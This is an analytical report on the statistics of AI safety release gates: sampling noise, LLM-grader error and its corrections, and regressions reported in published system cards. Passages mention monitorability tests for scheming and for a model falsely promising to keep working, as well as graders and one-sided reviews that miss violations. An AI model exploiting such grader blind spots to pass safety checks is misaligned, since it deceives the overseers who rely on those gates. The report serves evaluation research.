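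The remaining randomness comes partly from rounding in the hardware. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that outputs can change with the type and number of processors and with how many prompts they handle at once. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that the effect on word probabilities is negligible when they are near 0 or 1 but significant when they are between 0.2 and 0.8. Whether a model refuses a borderline prompt can therefore depend on the machine, but a model that is almost certain to refuse will probably do so on any machine.

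The effect on the final score can also be tiny. In *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026), separate launches of an 8-billion-parameter model agreed on 385 of 388 items in one experiment and on all 11,900 in another. Agents are more sensitive to such differences because an early one affects every later step. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text.

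### Differences caused by the test infrastructure

Changes in the test setup can shift every score in the same direction, and adding prompts does not average out the shift. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests how well agents complete tasks on a command line. Anthropic changed only the limits on computing resources, keeping the model, agent software and tasks the same. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones.

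Crashes caused part of the difference. Under the strictest limits, 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, compared with 0.5% without limits. Generous limits also let the model use approaches that needed more memory. On SWE-bench, where tasks need fewer resources, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises being skeptical of differences below 3 points on such tests unless the setups match. Terminal-Bench has since used the same method to calibrate time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

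A chatbot's replies can time out even if it only answers questions and so never runs out of memory while installing software. If 1% of replies time out and the tester counts them as failures, a model with a true rate of 96% has an expected score of just over 95%, and its chance of passing a 95% floor with 400 prompts falls from 87% to about 57%. For a relative floor, the developer can avoid much of this problem by testing both models on the same setup at the same time. If the developer instead compares a new score with a stored one, any change made in between can affect the comparison. *Dating the Model* (2026) identifies one such source of variation, the current date that some systems insert into a model's hidden instructions.

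### Intervals for small tests and rare violations

The bell-curve approximation is unreliable in small tests as well as for pass rates near 0% and 100%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of models whose true pass rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%. With 100 questions, 95% intervals based on this approximation contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

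That average understates the problem for strict safety floors. If a 99% floor is tested with 300 prompts, a model with one violation scores 99.67%. The bell-curve formula puts its lower 95% bound at 99.1%, so it passes the non-inferiority rule. But a model whose true rate is just below 99% has zero or one violation about 20% of the time, so the gate would release it about four times as often as the 5% limit allows.

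The exact Clopper-Pearson interval avoids this error by using the binomial distribution directly. After $k$ passes in $n$ prompts, the lower 95% bound is the pass rate at which a model would get $k$ or more passes exactly 5% of the time. For 299 passes out of 300, the bound is 98.4%, which is below the floor, so the model fails. Only a perfect score is enough, and a model just below the floor achieves one about 4.9% of the time. The choice of method hardly matters with a 95% floor and 400 prompts, where the bell-curve formula requires 387 passes and the exact test requires 388.

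A Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution for the true rate and updates it with the data. If every rate is equally likely beforehand, the distribution after $k$ passes is

$$\mathrm{Beta}(1+k,\; 1+n-k).$$

This gives about an 80% probability that the true rate is at least 99% after 299 passes out of 300, and about 95% after a perfect score. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, because exact intervals tend to be wider than necessary. A developer who has promised a strict limit on false releases may still prefer the exact interval, because its coverage is guaranteed whatever the true rate is.

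These simple intervals all assume that prompts are unrelated. In simulations with grouped questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that only a Bayesian model that accounted for the groups had the right coverage across the small test sizes they tried.

### The 40-floor gate with more realistic standard errors

The calculations below again use the candidate with a true rate of 96% on 40 floors of 95%, and the normal formula for the chance of passing all 40. The rows with ten answers assume that the model is inconsistent on 8% of prompts, and the rows with ten languages assume the correlation implied by Miller's MGSM figures.

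| Test for each floor | Standard error | Chance of passing one floor | Chance of passing all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 unrelated prompts, one answer each | 0.98 points | 84.6% | 0.13% |
| 400 unrelated prompts, ten answers each | 0.71 points | 91.9% | 3.5% |
| 40 requests in ten languages | 1.84 points | 70.6% | about 1 in a million |
| 4,000 unrelated prompts, one answer each | 0.31 points | 99.94% | 97.5% |
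| 400 requests in ten languages | 0.58 points | 95.7% | 17% |

With 4,000 prompts per floor, a tester who ignores that some prompts are translations of others would calculate a 97.5% chance that the candidate passes the gate, but the real chance is 17%. On average, the candidate would fail one or two floors per test, and ordinary standard errors would make those failures look more convincing than they are. To restore the 97.5% chance while keeping all ten languages, the developer would need about 1,400 different requests per floor, or 14,000 prompts.

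## Studies of grader error and disagreement

The standard errors calculated so far assume that the grader's marks are correct, but real graders make mistakes. A language model asked twice about the same borderline answer may mark it as a violation once and acceptable the next time. Such errors cancel out in a large test if they go both ways equally often, but a systematic error, such as treating every mention of a poison as dangerous, remains however large the test is.

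Even random errors rarely cancel out when graders check answers against a behavioral floor. Acceptable answers vastly outnumber violations, so a grader has many more chances to wrongly flag an acceptable answer than to miss a violation.

### The grader-error formula

A grader's sensitivity is the share of true violations that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flags. If a share $\theta$ of a model's answers truly violates the standard, the grader correctly flags a share of sensitivity × $\theta$. It also flags some of the remaining $1-\theta$ by mistake, so

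$$\text{observed violation rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times \theta + \text{false-positive rate} \times (1-\theta).$$

If a model has a true violation rate of 2%, a grader with 90% sensitivity and a 3% false-positive rate correctly flags 0.90 × 2% = 1.8% of answers and wrongly flags 0.03 × 98% = 2.94%. The observed violation rate is therefore about 4.7%, and more than half of the flagged answers are false alarms.

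With a ceiling of 4%, this model usually fails, and a larger test makes that wrong result more likely. Its chance of passing is about 29% with 400 prompts and about 1.4% with 4,000. A ceiling of 2.5% would fail even a model that never violated the standard, because the grader would still flag 3% of its answers.

The same grader would make the 40-floor gate much harder to pass. A candidate with a true pass rate of 96% would have an expected measured pass rate of 93.5%, and its chance of passing one 95% floor with 400 prompts would fall from 87% to about 13%. To raise its expected measured pass rate to 95%, it would have to cut its true violation rate from 4% to 2.3%.

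Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the direction of the bias depends on the true rate. This grader overstates violation rates below about 23%, where false alarms outnumber misses, and understates higher ones. Release ceilings are usually far below 23%, so false alarms matter most at those rates.

### Correcting the score

Solving the formula for $\theta$ gives

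$$\theta = \frac{\text{observed rate} - \text{false-positive rate}}{\text{sensitivity} - \text{false-positive rate}}.$$

In the example, the corrected rate is (4.74% − 3%) / 0.87 = 2%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language-model graders, as do Lee and colleagues.

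The developer has to estimate the grader's two error rates from a calibration set, a sample of answers that people have also labeled. Any error in those estimates carries over into the corrected score. Let $S$ be the sensitivity, $F$ the false-positive rate, $p$ the observed rate on $n$ answers, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ the numbers of violations and acceptable answers in the calibration set. The formula that Lee and colleagues use then becomes

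$$SE = \frac{1}{S-F}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \theta^2\,\frac{S(1-S)}{m_1} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{F(1-F)}{m_0}}.$$

Suppose people label 400 random answers, 8 of them violations, and the grader alone marks another 4,000.

| Method | Expected estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's marks, uncorrected | 4.7% | 0.34 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 2.0% | 1.07 points |
| The 400 human labels alone | 2.0% | 0.70 points |
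| PPI++ | 2.0% | 0.59 points |

The corrected score is less precise than an estimate from the 400 human labels alone. With only 392 acceptable answers, the estimated false-positive rate has a standard error of 0.86 percentage points, and nearly all of that error carries over to the corrected score.

PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, uses the human labels more efficiently. It starts from the violation rate people found in the calibration set. If the grader flags a larger share of answers there than in the larger set, the calibration set probably contains unusually many violations, so PPI++ lowers the estimate by part of the difference. A formula sets the size of that part, which shrinks toward zero for a useless grader. In this example, PPI++ makes an estimate from 400 human labels about as precise as one from 570 human labels alone.

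Published examples of adequate calibration sets often assume looser requirements than the 40-floor gate, which has only 1 point of slack. Lee and colleagues, for example, calculate that about 200 labels give a confidence interval less than 10 points wide in one case with an observed score of 30%.

### Certifying a ceiling with an imperfect grader

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, adjust the ceiling instead of the score. If the true violation rate must be below $\alpha$, the observed rate must be below

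$$\alpha' = F + (S-F)\,\alpha.$$

With the example grader, a true ceiling of 4% becomes an observed ceiling of 6.5%. The test then subtracts a margin from that ceiling for uncertainty in both the observed rate and the grader's error rates, which makes it a non-inferiority rule. With the calibration set above, the observed rate must be below about 4.8% to pass. The model with a true rate of 2% passes only about half the time, whereas an exact test on the 400 human labels alone would pass it about 72% of the time.

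Feng and colleagues derive when the grader improves on human labels alone. For this model and ceiling, a grader with 90% sensitivity does so only if its false-positive rate is below about 0.9%. At a rate of 0.5%, the model would pass roughly 90% of the time. A developer would therefore gain more by rewriting the grading instructions to prevent false positives than by grading more answers.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot answers with safety labels. The rate of false certifications stayed close to the intended 5%, but the method was more powerful than human labels alone only when the grader was reliable. Prediction-powered methods usually did better still. None of these methods matched a test given the grader's exact error rates, a difference the paper calls the "Oracle Gap".

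Feng and colleagues' main illustration uses 100 human labels, 10,000 grader marks and a tolerated failure rate of 25%. If the true failure rate were 2%, 100 labels would include about two failures, far too few to estimate the grader's sensitivity. The 5% guarantee is also approximate, and they warn that it may be inaccurate when failures are rare, as they are on most behavioral floors.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, make better use of a small calibration set by restricting the grader's error rates to a range that the human labels support. This restriction introduces a little bias, but it reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped answers by the grader's confidence.

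### Agreement between people and model graders

Studies often validate a grader by reporting how often it agrees with people, but graders with similar agreement rates can make opposite kinds of errors. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, annotators labeled 500 answers without seeing the grader's marks, and the grader agreed with them on 90.8%. It missed only 3 of 186 unsafe answers but flagged 43 of 314 safe ones because of their topic, although the content was harmless. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), two authors also labeled 200 answers blind, and the grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with them on 93%. Of its 14 errors, 13 were unsafe answers that it had labeled safe.

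The two graders have similar agreement figures but distort results in opposite directions, which a developer who saw only those figures would miss. The *SARSteer* grader had a false-positive rate of 13.7%, so a model with a true violation rate of 2% would appear to have a rate of about 15%. The distortion on a release test could be smaller, because the sample was stratified and may have contained more difficult answers than usual. The other grader would make unsafe models look better than they are.

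Graders can also agree often by chance when violations are rare. Two graders that each flag 8% of answers at random agree on 85% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports that two model graders agreed on 95.2% of their marks for unsafe compliance, but kappa was 0.67. The main grader's kappa with a human annotator was higher, at 0.86 on 185 answers, though that sample deliberately included extra unsafe ones.

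People also disagree with each other. *Chain of Risk* (2026) compared three human annotators and two model graders on a balanced sample of 80 examples. For final answers, the average kappa was 0.683 between two people and 0.741 between a person and a model. Some apparent grader error therefore comes from an unclear standard. The true score depends on a correct grader, but no grader can be correct about borderline answers until the developer decides how to classify them.

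Graders are least consistent where the standard is subtle. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as graders on 300 answers about regulated advice and automated decisions and 56 about violence and other overt harms, with the answers also translated into five languages. On the advice and decision questions, the grader Command-A gave matching safety verdicts across languages 98.7% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa, was only 0.09 because most of the agreement came from calling nearly everything safe. The graders were generally more reliable on overt harms. The study had no human labels, so it can't show which grader was right.

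### How much depends on the choice of grader

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured how much a safety score depends on each choice in the grading process. He collected 141 answers from four chatbots to demonstration prompts from *AILuminate* and had three models grade them, using up to five wordings of the grading instructions and eight repetitions. He then divided the variance of the average score among its sources:

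| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Overall strictness of the three graders | 43.8% |
| Differences among answers in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
| Graders disagreeing about particular answers | 16.7% |
| Graders reacting differently to the same wording | 12.4% |
| Wording of the instructions by itself | under 0.5% |

The three sources that involve the grader add up to 73%, or between 68% and 83% if any one grader is left out. About 94% of the answers were safe, and graders disagreed mostly about the rest, often over whether a refusal was adequate.

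In this application and another on political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that included all the measured sources. The larger standard errors describe how much a score might change if the developer picked another grader or wording. The score from a gate that always uses one grader doesn't vary in this way from test to test, but it has a constant offset that can be measured only by checking against human labels.

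Messing also simulated tests of different sizes with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. The target was the average over three graders and five wordings. With one grader and one wording, 95% intervals had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons but contained the target only 78% of the time with 2,000, because the extra data narrowed the interval around that grader's average. The result therefore measures dependence on the choice of grader rather than disagreement with human voters.

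Three graders are a small sample for estimating how much graders vary, so the exact percentages would probably change with another panel. MLCommons, which publishes *AILuminate*, paid for the work.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, reached a different result from Messing in tests of two small open models before and after further training. Most of the noise came from variation in the models' own answers, so adding questions improved precision more than a better grader would have. The results may differ largely because Kaplan measured changes in a model, where a grader's constant strictness cancels out, while Messing measured how much the score depended on the grader.

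### Using several graders

Averaging over several graders reduces the effect of any one grader's strictness. Messing projected that using three graders with three wordings each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of a single grading. Using five wordings and eight repetitions would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost of a single grading.

Adding graders to a panel has limited benefit because graders make many of the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine graders on a text-classification task had an average correlation of 0.39. By the design-effect formula for related prompts, the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent graders. The nine graders unanimously gave the wrong answer on 5.1% of the items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten graders were equivalent to 3.5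 independent ones, and that using different model families or instruction styles did not remove the shared errors. A panel therefore protects well against one eccentric grader but poorly against a misunderstanding that most language models share.

### Relative floors and a change of model

A relative floor avoids much of the problem if the grader has the same error rates on both models, because the false positives cancel and the observed difference is the true difference multiplied by $S-F$. With the example grader, a true increase of 1 point in violations appears as 0.87 points, and an unchanged model shows no change on average. Kaplan relies on this cancellation but notes that the comparison fails to detect a change confined to the kinds of violations the grader misses.

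Retraining can also change how often the grader is wrong. If the false-positive rate is 1 point higher on the candidate's answers than on the incumbent's, the candidate appears almost 1 point worse, which uses up nearly all of a 1-point tolerance. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) found that changes such as the style of the answers could raise a safety grader's rate of missed violations by up to 24 points on the same data. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which studied attacks meant to bypass safety training, found that graders validated on one model's answers did worse on other models' answers.

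Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the Rogan–Gladen correction can make a comparison between two models less accurate. On biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One grader was much better at assessing Qwen's answers, and its raw marks put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting those marks with one set of estimated error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points.

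Estimating the error rates separately for each model gave an interval more than 100 points wide. PPI++ with separate calibration sets correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true lead. On mathematics questions, where the models were nearly equal, PPI++ gave a difference close to zero. The shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind with that grader, even though the data did not clearly show that the grader treated the models differently.

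Lee and colleagues favor the Rogan–Gladen correction because it remains valid when the mix of answers changes, as long as the error rates stay the same. Fiedler's results suggest that a developer should check whether the error rates have stayed the same for every candidate. The check requires new human labels, which removes much of the saving. With 400 labels for each of 40 floors, one candidate would need 16,000 labels.

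### How one grader can create a false conflict

Developers often use the same grader for several floors, so a single error can make two of them look contradictory. Suppose the right response to some requests is a safe partial answer, such as explaining why two household chemicals are dangerous together without describing how to produce the gas. The grader may mark this answer as harmful because of its topic, and also as a refusal because the model withheld something.

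Suppose 12% of the prompts in a test call for such an answer, and the model gives one each time. Its responses to the other prompts include true violations on 1% of all test prompts and needless refusals on another 1%. If each rate can be at most 5%, the model meets both floors. But the grader counts every such answer as both a violation and a refusal, so it reports 13% for each, and the model appears to miss both floors.

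Retraining appears to confirm a conflict. If the model instead refuses all the partial-answer requests, the grader reports 1% violations and 13% refusals. If it answers them all in full, the grader reports 13% violations and 1% refusals. If it refuses half and answers the other half in full, the grader reports 7% of each. No mixture passes, because the grader counts each of these responses against at least one floor. The combined total is therefore at least 14%, while the two ceilings together allow only 10%.

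The conflict exists only in the grading, and larger tests would make it look more certain. Retraining also does harm: the original model actually met both floors, but each retrained version gives needless refusals or dangerous answers where the original responded correctly. A developer who mistook the grader's figures for the true trade-off between safety and helpfulness might then relax a floor to accommodate the worse model.

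Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5, used as a grader, marked most answers to the advice and decision questions as unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. The other five graders did not. Almost none of the answers were refusals, so a developer relying on Haiku's grades would conclude that the model could become safe only by refusing. If the developer also set a floor for avoiding needless refusals on the same questions, the two requirements would seem incompatible.

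### The risk of rechecking only the failures

Human review of doubtful results can expose such mistakes, but reviewers who check only the answers that the grader flagged can remove false alarms and never find a missed violation. Teams may be tempted to limit review in this way because the flagged answers are few and block the release. In the sample from *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, such a review would have corrected one of the 14 errors.

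After such a review, the measured violation rate equals the true rate multiplied by the sensitivity. With 90% sensitivity, a written ceiling of 4% allows a true rate of up to 4.4%. If a change in writing style lowered the sensitivity to 66%, the same ceiling would allow up to 6.1%. The developer may not notice, since every correction the reviewers made was right.

Reviewing only the floors that a candidate failed creates a similar bias, even if reviewers check every answer on those floors. Grading errors in the candidate's favor on the other floors go uncorrected, so the review can release a blocked candidate but can't block one that would have been released. Retesting failed floors on new prompts has the same effect. A violating candidate with a 5% chance of passing a floor has a 9.75% chance if it gets one independent retest after failing.

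A developer can avoid this by deciding in advance to review every floor within a set distance of its threshold, above or below. Reviewers should see a random sample of both flagged and unflagged answers without knowing the grader's marks. If they label one in five of the unflagged answers, each missed violation they find counts as five.

Finding missed violations by sampling unflagged answers takes many reviews. In a test of 1,000 answers with the example grader and a true violation rate of 2%, the grader leaves about 953 answers unflagged, and only two of them are violations. Reviewers who sampled 200 of the 953 would probably find neither. If they found none, the 95% upper bound on the share of violations among the unflagged answers would still be about 1.5%, so these answers could add as much as 1.4 percentage points to the overall violation rate.

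Reviewers can use their time better if the grader flags doubtful cases. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a grader that searches the web when it is uncertain and leaves the answer for a person if it is still uncertain afterward. It uses human-labeled examples to set the threshold so that, with high confidence, the error rate among the answers it grades stays below a chosen limit. The experiments left out the human review and excluded the uncertain answers. A release gate couldn't safely exclude them, because violations and needless refusals are hardest to tell apart in borderline answers, and a score without those answers would describe an easier test.

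## What published model documentation shows about apparent regressions

Most public evidence about how developers treat low scores comes from the documents they release with new models, which OpenAI calls system cards and Google DeepMind calls model cards. These documents list the new model's scores beside those of earlier models, often with a comment on the scores that fell. Nobody outside the companies knows the true scores, so readers can judge from a card whether the published numbers support the company's interpretation, but not whether the release decision was right.

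### Release thresholds without numbers

The OpenAI and Google cards mostly report scores. Several mention a threshold that the model had to meet but don't give its value. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, reports that the model "meets safety launch requirements" on image prompts about self-harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, "meets our safety bar" for sexual content. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) both report that the models met "required launch thresholds" for child safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions new "blocking alignment evaluations" before wider internal use of the model. These are parts of real release gates, but without the thresholds readers can't tell how close a model came to failing.

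For most other behaviors, the cards don't describe a blocking floor. OpenAI uses its published evaluations "as one part of our decision-making", according to a company statement quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. Even a large drop doesn't automatically stop a release. On prompts that seek gratuitously gory content, GPT-5.5 gave acceptable answers 80.0% of the time, compared with 70.8%, 60.0% and 58.5% for the three GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI acknowledged the drop and released all three.

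### The McNemar test in the GPT-5.5 Instant card

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) compares the model with GPT-5.3 Instant, the previous production model, on eight categories of disallowed content. The prompts come from real conversations that OpenAI's existing models handled poorly, so the scores are lower than they would be in everyday use. An asterisk marks each change that is statistically significant under an exact paired McNemar test.

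The test ignores every prompt on which both models passed or both failed, because those prompts don't show which model is better. Let $b$ be the number of prompts that only the old model passed and $c$ the number that only the new model passed. If the models were equally good, each of these $b+c$ prompts would be as likely to favor one as the other, like a coin flip. When $b$ is larger than $c$, the two-sided p-value is

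$$p = 2\sum_{k=b}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac12\right)^{b+c}.$$

If the new model fails four prompts that the old one passed and fixes none, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%. With six such failures and no fixes, it is 3.1%, below the usual 5% level.

OpenAI marked a 5.1-point fall in the pass rate for sexual content, from 85.7% to 80.6%, but not a 7.7-point fall for hate, from 90.4% to 82.7%. This is probably because the hate test was much smaller.

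OpenAI doesn't give the sizes of these tests, but they can be estimated from the scores. Every extremism score in its cards for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6 is 92.5%, 94.3%, 96.2%, 98.1% or 100%. These match 49, 50, 51, 52 and 53 passes out of 53, so the extremism test probably has 53 conversations. The same reasoning suggests about 52 conversations for hate, just over 60 for gore and about 133 for sexual content.

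| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | Inferred net loss | Marked as significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 100% | 94.3% | 3 conversations | No |
| Hate | 90.4% | 82.7% | 4 conversations | No |
| Sexual content | 85.7% | 80.6% | 6 or 7 conversations | Yes |
| Gore | 86.7% | 70.3% | about 10 conversations | Yes |

A net loss of four conversations can't give a p-value below 12.5%. A net loss of six can be significant, but only if the models rarely disagreed. If the new model failed six conversations that the old one passed and fixed none, the p-value would be 3.1%. If it failed ten and fixed four, the net loss would still be six, but the p-value would be 18%.

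### What a nonsignificant fall leaves open

OpenAI calls GPT-5.5 Instant "comparable" to its predecessor on every category except gore and sexual content. Like a pass under the no-detected-harm rule, this doesn't show that behavior held steady. On the hate prompts, the violation rate rose from 9.6% to 17.3%. If five of the 52 conversations got worse and one got better, a rough 95% interval for the change in that rate runs from a 1-point fall to a 17-point rise. The model would then pass this category under the non-inferiority rule only if the tolerance were at least about 15 points.

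A test of this size would also miss most real declines. If 10% of such conversations truly got worse and 2.3% got better, a McNemar test on 52 of them would detect the change at the 5% level only about 19% of the time. In the extremism category, where GPT-5.3 Instant had a perfect score, the new model would have to fail at least six conversations, or 11% of the test, for the decline to be significant.

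The scores are more worrying together than separately. The card has 15 scores of this kind, covering text prompts, image prompts and long simulated conversations, and 13 fell. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, 13 or more would fall about 0.4% of the time. Three of the old model's scores were already 100% and could not rise. Of the other 12, 10 fell, and 10 or more would fall about 1.9% of the time. These probabilities are too low because the scores are not independent. For example, a change in writing style that the grader tends to mark down could lower many of them at once. The pattern is still better evidence of a small general decline than any one score, and testing each category separately can't detect it.

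Comparing each model only with its predecessor can also hide a gradual decline. On requests for help with violent wrongdoing, the GPT-5.6 card gives pass rates of 97.5% for GPT-5.2, 97.1% for GPT-5.4, 94.0% for GPT-5.5 and 93.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The violation rate more than doubled over these releases, yet OpenAI describes the GPT-5.6 models as similar to earlier ones except on gore.

Some of that decline may come from changes in measurement. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reported a pass rate of 97.9% for GPT-5.5 in this category, compared with 94.0% in the July card. The model's self-harm score also fell between the two cards, from 95.9% to 91.7%. OpenAI warns that it tests recent versions of its older models, and that its policies, graders and data change over time. The scores for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are identical in both cards, which suggests that OpenAI reprinted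 them instead of testing those models again. On violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.6 Sol is 4.5 points below GPT-5.5's April score but only 0.6 points below its July score. A model can therefore pass or fail a relative floor depending on when the developer tested the incumbent.

### Error bars and corrections for many categories

The GPT-5.5 Instant card doesn't mention a correction for the number of categories. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI says it made no such correction in its deployment simulation. The company took real ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the last answer in each, and labeled the results automatically. It then compared the violation rates of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 at a 10% significance level using Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed.

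Two changes in disallowed content were statistically significant at the 10% level. Violations involving sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, and those involving mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. At that level, up to one in ten unchanged categories would be flagged by chance, so either result could be a false alarm. But correcting for multiple comparisons would make real harm harder to detect, as it does under any rule that requires only that no harm be detected. Omitting the correction makes sense if a flagged result leads to further investigation rather than an automatic block. OpenAI judged that the rise in sexual content did not materially change the model's risk.

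The simulation was also much larger than the tests on difficult prompts. A rise from 0.05% to 0.07% needs roughly 80,000 or more answers from each model to be significant at this level. The larger sample reduces sampling noise but not grader error, and OpenAI cautions that the automatic labels may be imprecise for such rare behaviors.

Some cards include confidence intervals, but these may cover only part of the noise. For its tests of dangerous capabilities in GPT-5.2, OpenAI calculated 95% intervals by resampling the model's attempts at each problem. It notes that this leaves out the variation between problems and can make the intervals too narrow. The GPT-6 Astra card has 95% intervals for a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Nineteen days after publishing that card, OpenAI corrected its health scores because it had misconfigured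 the test, a mistake that no interval calculated from the original answers would have revealed.

### Regressions that OpenAI attributed to the test

In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI reports that regressions in most categories were not statistically significant, but it does not name the exceptions. The largest falls were from 94.3% to 86.8% for hate and from 100% to 92.5% for extremism. If each test had 53 conversations, each fall amounts to four conversations. OpenAI traced the hate score to permitted translation requests but gave no explanation for the extremism score. In the July card, GPT-5.5 scores 100% on hate and still 92.5% on extremism. The new hate score supports OpenAI's explanation, though the company had also merged the hate category with harassment by then.

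GPT-5.2 Instant resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-5.1 Instant. OpenAI attributed some of the errors to the grader, but the rest appeared to be a real regression on illicit behavior, which it planned to investigate for future updates. It didn't say how many errors were of each kind. This explanation is more credible than one that blamed the grader for every error, but OpenAI released the model before finding the cause of the regression.

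Reading individual answers can also reveal a conflict that a score doesn't show. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts, GPT-5.2 Thinking was more likely than earlier models to invent an answer, partly because some prompts required a strict format, such as a single integer. The model couldn't both follow the format and explain that the image was missing. This conflict came from OpenAI's prompts, so changing them would remove it without lowering any floor.

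OpenAI has also dropped tests after poor results. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports large falls on two tests of monitorability, which is how well a monitor can detect certain behaviors by reading a model's written reasoning. On the Anti-Scheming test, reviewers examined false alarms and missed cases and found that the monitor and the grader were applying different standards. On the Memory test, they examined false alarms and suspected a similar mismatch, but couldn't fully rule out a real problem. OpenAI dropped both tests until it could improve them. The reasons are plausible, but dropping faulty tests only when they give bad results makes the remaining scores look better, because equally faulty tests with good results stay in use.

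An improvement in behavior can look like a regression. In another monitorability test, the monitor has to detect when a model falsely promises to keep working after the conversation ends. GPT-5.6 Sol made such promises much less often than GPT-5.5, so each data point had only two to five cases, and these were unusually hard to detect. The monitoring score fell, and OpenAI called the apparent regression highly uncertain.

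Measurement error becomes a less convincing explanation if the same problem keeps returning. When an estimate suggested that GPT-5.5 fabricated facts more often than GPT-5.4, OpenAI suspected that removing personal information from the conversations had caused false positives, and promised to investigate. When discussing increases in the GPT-5.6 simulation, OpenAI again played down fabricated facts, this time because the rate was very low and the grader for that category was known to be less precise. Both explanations could be correct, but confirming them would require checking the grader against human labels.

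### Google's small changes and manual reviews

The Gemini 3.1 Pro card lists changes from Gemini 3 Pro on five automated tests, of which three measure safety, one measures tone and one measures unjustified refusals. The largest change is 0.33 percentage points. Google DeepMind doesn't give the number of prompts or confidence intervals, so a reader can't tell whether changes this small are more than noise. If the two models disagreed on 1% of prompts, it would take about 38,000 prompts for a change of 0.1 points to be significant at the 5% level.

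The changes in the Gemini 3.8 Flash card are larger. The violation rate in the multilingual safety test rose by 5.4 points from Gemini 3.7 Flash, a result Google DeepMind describes as having "regressed slightly". Sampling noise probably doesn't explain this unless the test was small. Even if the models disagreed on 10% of prompts, about 130 prompts would be enough to make the change significant. Unjustified refusals also rose, by 1.1 points. The two tests use different prompts, but the results don't suggest that the model became less safe because it refused less.

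Both cards contain the same sentence about a manual review, which found that the losses were "overwhelmingly either a) false positives or b) not egregious". A false positive is a grading error, so removing it makes the score more accurate, but a violation that is "not egregious" still counts against a floor on the violation rate. Without separate numbers for the two groups, a reader can't calculate a corrected score.

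Google says in its model cards that it reviews flagged content, but not whether its reviewers also read a sample of the answers that passed. If they didn't, the review could only improve the candidate's score. Google also doesn't say whether the previous model's flagged answers got the same review, which matters when the floor is set relative to that model's score.

Suppose both models are tested with the grader from the earlier example, which catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 3% of acceptable answers. If the old model's true violation rate is 2%, its measured rate is 4.7%. If the new model's true rate is 4% and reviewers remove all the false positives from its results, its measured rate is 3.6%. The new model then appears safer than the old one even though it commits violations twice as often.

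### The developers' case for investigating flagged scores

Developers have good reasons to examine low scores closely. If OpenAI had accepted GPT-5.5's hate score and retrained the model to refuse those translations, it would have made the model worse at an allowed task. In a violation rate, a slightly inappropriate sentence also counts the same as detailed help with a serious crime, so someone has to read the answers to judge their severity. Google DeepMind says it reviews flagged answers to find the worst ones.

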